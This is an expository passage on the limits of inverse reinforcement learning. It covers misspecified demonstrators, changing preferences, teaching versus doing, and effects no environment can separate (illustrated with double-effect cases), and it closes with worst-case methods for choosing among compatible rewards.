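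Theoretical results are less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, under nearly all the usual models of behaviour, a learner that is mistaken about the dynamics or the discount factor can infer a reward with the wrong best policies. It adds that these policies will presumably be similar to the right ones if the mistake is small. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

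In an appendix, Villin and colleagues give a more favourable bound for their method of choosing environments. They assume that the demonstrator acts on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment. The learner's loss then includes an extra term, proportional to the demonstrator's worst loss, that more demonstrations don't remove. For example, a courier who dislikes crossing the bed as much as 5.5 extra steps, but acts as if it were 5, will tend to cross when the detour adds 5.25 steps, losing 0.25. A robot that learns from this courier will do the same.

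Misjudging the demonstrator's noisiness has a similar effect, because it amounts to multiplying every reward by the same number. The bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

This bound doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding, because it covers only mistakes that look like the same nearby reward in every environment. It doesn't cover a demonstrator whose noisiness changes between environments. In the earlier gardener example, a 2% change was enough to make someone acting out of habit look like someone who loves the garden.

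### When a new setting changes the person

People may also want different things in different settings. The courier may hate trampling tulips outside a school but not mind it behind a warehouse. The courier may also take a new path for a week because it is new, or keep to the old one out of habit, as some overtrained rats kept pressing a lever. A learner that assumes a single w will treat all these choices as evidence about the same number.

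Economists assume that people's preferences are stable when they predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time. The researchers inferred people's preferences under the high tax and used them to predict that lowering it and raising the tax on petrol would make most Danes better off and reduce pollution. The prediction could fail if cheaper cars changed what people wanted from a car, for instance by making ownership less of a status symbol.

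Asking people questions instead of changing their environment doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also show why a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they may have come to want it, or the advert may have made them act against what they want, and both explanations predict the same purchases.

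*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) attributes such changes to attention. A robot first watches demonstrations without giving guidance, then draws the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes that the person's reward stays the same but that they took different features into account in each set. If the courier starts to avoid the flowerbed after the robot mentions the flowers, the robot infers that they always cared about the flowers but hadn't been paying attention to them. That is often plausible, but the mention may also have made them start to care.

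The biggest changes in setting are the most informative, but they are also the most likely to disturb the person. The best second environment for the gardener swapped the effects of the two actions. Hershberger did something similar with his chicks by reversing the runway, and most of their attempts to reach the food failed.

For the garden lover, let p again be the chance that each action has the other's effect in the second environment, and suppose habit raises the log odds of the gardener's old choices there by d. A learner that doesn't account for the habit then underestimates the garden's value by d/(1.8p). If d grows in proportion to p, this error is the same for every p, and the learner should make the largest change it can because that requires the least data.

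But d may grow faster than p. Suppose d = 0.9p². Habit then hardly matters after a small change, but it leaves the gardener choosing at random when the actions are fully exchanged. Suppose also that the garden is worth 1, and that the learner knows the first policy exactly and sees 1,000 choices in the second environment.

| p | Error from habit | Typical error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
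| 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

A moderate change works best here. With a million choices, the best change would be much smaller, at about p = 0.05, because more data reduces the error from chance but not the error from habit. A learner who can collect a lot of data should therefore stay closer to settings the demonstrator knows.

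The learner can also reduce d by letting the gardener practise before it starts recording. At the end, it can return the gardener to the first environment. If they no longer behave as they did there before, something about them has changed. This check won't detect preferences that switch back with the setting, like the courier's feelings about tulips outside a school.

### Doing and showing

People who know that somebody is learning from them often change what they do. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, with experiments from 2016) asked 60 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clear earlier than others. People who were showing a partner took these clearer routes in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared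 with 1.05 for the rest, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In a second experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing went out of their way to visit safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task.

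Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm that expects ordinary behaviour. It inferred the rewards more accurately from the routes of the people who were showing. But they had prevented the algorithm from giving any colour a positive value. Without this restriction, it could have wrongly inferred from repeated visits to a safe colour that the person liked that colour. A courier who is indifferent to the flowers might walk back and forth across the bed to show a robot that this is allowed, and the robot might infer that the courier enjoys it.

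Their model of teaching first calculates, for each possible route, how likely an observer who expects ordinary behaviour would be to infer the right reward. It then assumes that the teacher chooses routes in proportion to these probabilities, or to a power of them if the teacher is more determined to be clear.

Suppose a robot knows that the courier's w is either −5.5 or 0 and considers both equally likely. The detour adds 7 steps, and the courier's noisiness, λ, is 1. A courier with w = −5.5 who is just working takes the detour 18% of the time, since crossing the bed is slightly better for them. A courier with w = 0 almost never takes it, so taking it is strong evidence that w = −5.5. According to the model, a courier with w = −5.5 who is teaching takes the detour 69% of the time.

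Teaching helps if the robot only has to decide between these two values, because each trip then provides more than four times as much evidence on average. But it misleads a robot that treats w as unknown and estimates it from how often the courier takes the detour. That robot infers w = −7.8 and will later take detours the courier wouldn't think worthwhile.

A robot that expects to be taught can make the opposite mistake. If the courier with w = −5.5 is just working, they take the detour far less often than a teacher with the same w would. After enough trips, a robot choosing between the two values concludes that the courier doesn't mind the flowers at all. The robot therefore needs to know whether the courier is working or teaching, and the easiest way to ensure this is to tell the courier which to do.

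## Effects that no available environment separates

Even if the courier knows the map, wants the same things everywhere, never errs and isn't performing for anyone, the learner may be unable to tell which effects the courier wants. Some effects can't occur separately, and some are outside the courier's control. Others would occur separately only in an environment that the learner doesn't have, hasn't thought of or shouldn't build.

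### Dead, or only seeming dead

Philosophers call one version of this the problem of closeness. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) illustrates it with a party of cave explorers whose fat leader gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises inside. The others could use a stick of dynamite and then say they aimed only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse because the two effects are too close, but would struggle to say how close two effects must be for such an excuse to fail.

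Bennett shows in *Morality and Consequences* that the deletion test doesn't solve the problem. He asks whether believing that no civilians would die would have made each of the two bombers less likely to fly. The answer depends on which of the bomber's other beliefs would also change.

| What the pilot now believes | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| No civilians will die, and nothing else changes | flies | flies |
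| No civilians will die, and neither the causes nor the effects of their deaths will occur | stays at home | stays at home |
| No civilians will die, and the effects of their deaths won't occur | stays at home | flies |

In the second row, Strategic Bomber concludes that his bombs will miss the factory, since destroying it would kill the people nearby. Bennett adopts the reading in the third row because it is the only one that separates the pilots.

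He then uses the test to draw a finer distinction. Terror Bomber needs the enemy to believe until the end of the war that the civilians are dead, so their bodies only have to stop working until then. The bomber would fly the same raid even if he expected them to revive after the surrender. According to the test, he therefore intends their bodies to stop working but doesn't intend anyone to die.

Bennett finds this absurd but can't find a faulty step. The same reasoning gives a sensible answer about a politician who breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but would have done the same if it were going to recover in January, so the union's permanent end is a side effect.

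*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that the bomber does intend people's deaths, because his chosen way of making them seem dead is to make them dead. It concedes that this simple reply won't answer more sophisticated cases. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that the reply may also commit us to saying that people who kill an attacker in self-defence intend the death, even though it seems plausible that they intend only to stop the attack.

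Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the question of whether the harm is intended. His version of the doctrine counts against deliberately involving people in something for one's own purposes when this will harm them, whether or not one intends the harm. Terror Bomber involves the civilians in this way and Strategic Bomber doesn't.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that this brings the problem back. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out and lies to Sam to get him out of the library. Sam is on his way to the coffeehouse when a drunk driver kills him. Jack used Sam and harm followed, so Quinn's definition puts him in the same category as Terror Bomber. Quinn could require the harm to come from the specific part of the plan that served the agent's purpose. That would clear Jack, because he needed Sam to leave the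 library but didn't need him to travel to the coffeehouse. But it would arguably clear Terror Bomber too, because he needed the civilians only to seem dead and might have faked their deaths with special effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

### Imagined cases as evidence

A learner can estimate how much Terror Bomber values the deaths themselves, separately from what he intended. If he would accept slightly more risk to himself to fool the enemy with harmless special effects instead, the deaths have a negative value for him.

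If no such raid is possible, the learner can only ask the pilot to imagine it. Bennett discusses Gilbert Harman's suggestion that we shouldn't say someone intends one effect without the other if they have only ever thought of the two as a lump, even if they would choose between them when offered the choice. Bennett replies that the distinction only has to cross the person's mind, perhaps because somebody asks the test question. But the learner's question may create the distinction it was supposed to detect. The pilot's answer is then some evidence of what he would do if special effects became available, but poor evidence of what moved him when he flew.

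Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that the best guide to what someone intends is our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, rather than any distinction the person draws privately. Bombing people presumably counts as killing them, even if the pilot tells himself otherwise.

Better technology could separate death from seeming death, but some effects can't be separated even in imagination. In a two-person race without ties, one runner wins exactly when the other loses. A reward of 10 for winning, a reward of 10 for the rival's defeat and a reward of 5 for each all give the same total in every possible environment, so they are the same reward function described in different ways. We might still think less of a runner who cared only about the rival's defeat, but a reward function can't represent that difference in motive.

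### A bell that nobody can stop

Suppose church bells ring for an hour at noon. The courier hears them everywhere in town, including at the depot, and can do nothing about them. If the ringing is worth b to the courier, they get b whatever they do, so a courier with b = −3 makes the same choices as one with b = 3.

Rolland and colleagues call a variable like this exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its present one and not on the demonstrator's actions. They prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward.

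We can see why by writing z for the state of the bells and adding any function g(z) to the reward. The demonstrator's total then rises by

g(z₀) + γg(z₁) + γ²g(z₂) + …

where the subscripts count steps. No action affects any of these terms, so every policy gains the same amount on average and the best policy stays the best. The bells may ring more often in some towns than in others, but within each town, the extra amount is still the same for every policy.

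The learner can still discover preferences that depend on both the bells and something the courier controls. For example, if the courier avoids the churchyard only while the bells are ringing, the learner will be able to see that pattern in the courier's routes.

We can predict what the courier will do without knowing the hidden part. For the firm whose productivity was exogenous, Rolland and colleagues could still use data from two environments to predict investment in a third, where productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large.

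Uncertainty about b, the value of the noon bells to the courier, can cause harm if somebody gives the delivery robot a key to the bell tower. Suppose silencing the bells for the noon hour takes the robot away from work worth 1 to the courier. If b is −3, silencing them makes the courier better off by 2, but if b is 3, it makes the courier worse off by 4. The robot could watch deliveries for years and get no evidence about which value is correct.

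Giving the courier the key would reveal b, but the bells would then no longer be exogenous. A learner who can't give the courier the key can still ask the courier to compare a noon with bells to a noon without them.

### What the available environments leave out

The courier has no such trouble influencing whether flowers get trampled, since they could stay at the depot. But if every available town has only one path, and it crosses a flowerbed, the learner can find only the sum of the parcel's value, x, and the flowerbed's, w. The two-part bound of Villin and colleagues limits how much this kind of gap can matter in a new environment. Written out for n demonstrations chosen by their method, it is roughly

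C₁/n + C₂ × g⊥ × B².

Here C₁ and C₂ don't depend on n, apart from logarithmic factors. B is a limit on the size of the reward's weights, and the learner has to know B beforehand. A direction is hidden if no available environment reveals anything about it, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on the hidden directions. More demonstrations reduce only the first term.

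For example, take the noisy courier with λ = 10, x = 40 and w = −5.5. From the one-path towns, the learner can infer that x + w is 34.5. If it splits this sum equally between x and w, it sets w to 17.25. Suppose a robot with this reward then works in a town that has a second path of the same length around the flowerbed. The courier would cross the bed on 37% of trips there, and the robot crosses on 85%. This lowers the courier's reward by an average of 2.7 per trip. Watching more deliveries in the one-path towns would not reduce this loss.

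The learner can check for hidden directions before it sees any demonstrations. The directions an environment reveals don't depend on the demonstrator's reward, so Villin and colleagues calculate them for a demonstrator that acts at random. The learner does this for every available environment, combines the results, and compares them with the directions that matter in the new environment. If the available environments reveal all those directions, the second term is zero.

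Otherwise, g⊥ depends on the unknown reward, but the learner can sometimes bound it. The curvature for a choice between two routes is at most 1/(4λ). In the courier example, half of the curvature lies along the hidden direction, so g⊥ is at most 1/(8λ), or 0.0125.

In experiments by Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment could transfer worse than simple imitation. When the ten available environments all differed to a similar degree, imitating the demonstrator in one of them led to a worst loss of 0.15 in new environments, compared with 0.18 when a reward was inferred from one of them.

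### Effects missing from the learner's description

This check covers only features that the learner has listed. Villin and colleagues assume that it knows every feature the reward depends on.

Suppose every detour around the flowerbed passes a barking dog, which is worth −3 to the courier, but the learner's map shows only steps and flowers. The courier will take a detour only if it adds fewer than 2.5 steps, so the learner concludes that w is −2.5. More demonstrations with detours past the dog will support the same estimate. If the dog ignores the robot, a robot using this estimate will wrongly cross the flowerbed to save 3 steps, because the true w is −5.5.

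Varying the surroundings helps even if the learner doesn't know what to look for. If only some detours pass the dog, the courier will refuse a 3-step detour on one street and take a 5-step detour on another. No single w is consistent with both choices, so a learner who assumes the courier chooses perfectly can tell that something is missing, though not what. A learner who assumes the courier's choices are noisy might attribute the inconsistency to noise and settle on an intermediate value of w.

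The three features that let Rolland and colleagues identify the firm's reward could have hidden a similar mistake. Suppose the managers had also valued a large workforce, and the workforce had always grown in proportion to the firm's remaining capital. The method would have counted the value they placed on the workforce as part of the value they placed on capital, and the result would have looked just as exact.

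### Tests that nobody should run

Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and compares them with imaginary gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. A learner could safely tell the two apart by replacing the oil with harmless oil and telling the sellers. The merchants would keep selling it, but the gravediggers would have no reason to. The learner could also measure how much the merchants mind the deaths by offering them safe oil at a higher price.

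Testing whether the merchants like the deaths is more dangerous. To test for a positive w, the learner moved the flowerbed off the route and watched whether the courier still went there. The equivalent test would give the merchants a chance to poison people for no profit. The learner could fake the danger, but it would have to deceive the merchants into believing the danger was real. If they saw through the deception, it would learn little from their choices.

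Other tests are too expensive or disruptive to run. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effects depend on how much investors want to trade. Observing those effects directly would require imposing the tax on a real market. They suggest a learner could instead watch one demonstrator adapt as its environment changes over time, which happens constantly in economics and finance. The learner then gets new environments without creating them, but can't choose which effects they separate.

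### When hidden differences matter

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every available environment, a learner that only wants to predict behaviour in similar settings doesn't need to know which is correct. Watching a demonstrator in those settings would reveal nothing new about the reward.

It is false for the robot with the key to the bell tower, which can do something the courier never could, and for the robot in the town with a second path, where even the courier would reveal something new.

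A hidden difference in intention may also matter when we judge people for what they have already done. Bennett thinks that intentions have no place in the rules we use to decide what to do, but partly determine how much we should blame someone afterwards. Two pilots who flew one raid each and then retired may never behave differently from each other, but a court might still want to know whether either was trying to kill children.

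Philosophers disagree about how much this should affect the verdict. Foot says that both the merchants and the gravediggers would be murderers in law and in morality, although only the gravediggers intend the deaths. Bennett can't find a moral difference between the two bombers if the deaths are equally certain, but he thinks it matters a great deal what someone is knowingly prepared to bring about. A learner can infer that from a single raid if it knows what the pilot expected.

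### Choosing for the worst case

A learner that has to act before it can resolve the ambiguity can at least limit the damage. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option x that achieves

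min over x of the max over R of L(R, x),

where R is any reward that still fits and L is the loss in the intended use if R is the true reward. The resulting worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use. If it is too large, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest answers given by any reward compatible with the available information about that person's preferences, then reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, Alice valued balls, squares and triangles along a road, and the algorithm had six pieces of information about her preferences. The compatible answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so it reported 0.2, with a maximum possible error of 0.82. Picking a compatible reward arbitrarily would have allowed an error of up to 1.64.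 The true answer was 0.39, but because the range includes zero, Rob-ReL couldn't determine which policy Alice preferred.

The same approach can help a robot choose between crossing the courier's flowerbed and taking a 3-step detour.

| Possible values of w | Worst loss from crossing | Worst loss from the detour | Safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 to 16 | 13 | 19 | through the flowerbed |
| −16 to 0 | 13 | 3 | around it |

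In the first row, the safer route is through the flowers, because the courier might strongly prefer them flattened. If the learner can rule that out, the detour becomes safer. A robot that chooses at random could do better still. In the first row, crossing with probability 19/32 reduces the worst average loss to 7.7.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli use the average of the compatible rewards to carry behaviour over to new environments. They derive a formula for this average under three models of how the demonstrator chooses. The average depends only on the demonstrator's policy and the states it visits, so the learner doesn't need to search through all the compatible rewards.

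In the flowerbed example, if every w in the range counts equally, the average is 0 in the first row and −8 in the second. A robot that used this average would choose the same routes as one that picked the safer route in the table. With several unknowns, the two approaches can disagree, because a choice that works well on average may be disastrous under a few of the compatible rewards. The average also depends on how much weight each reward gets, and the learner can't infer those weights from demonstrations that all the rewards fit equally well.
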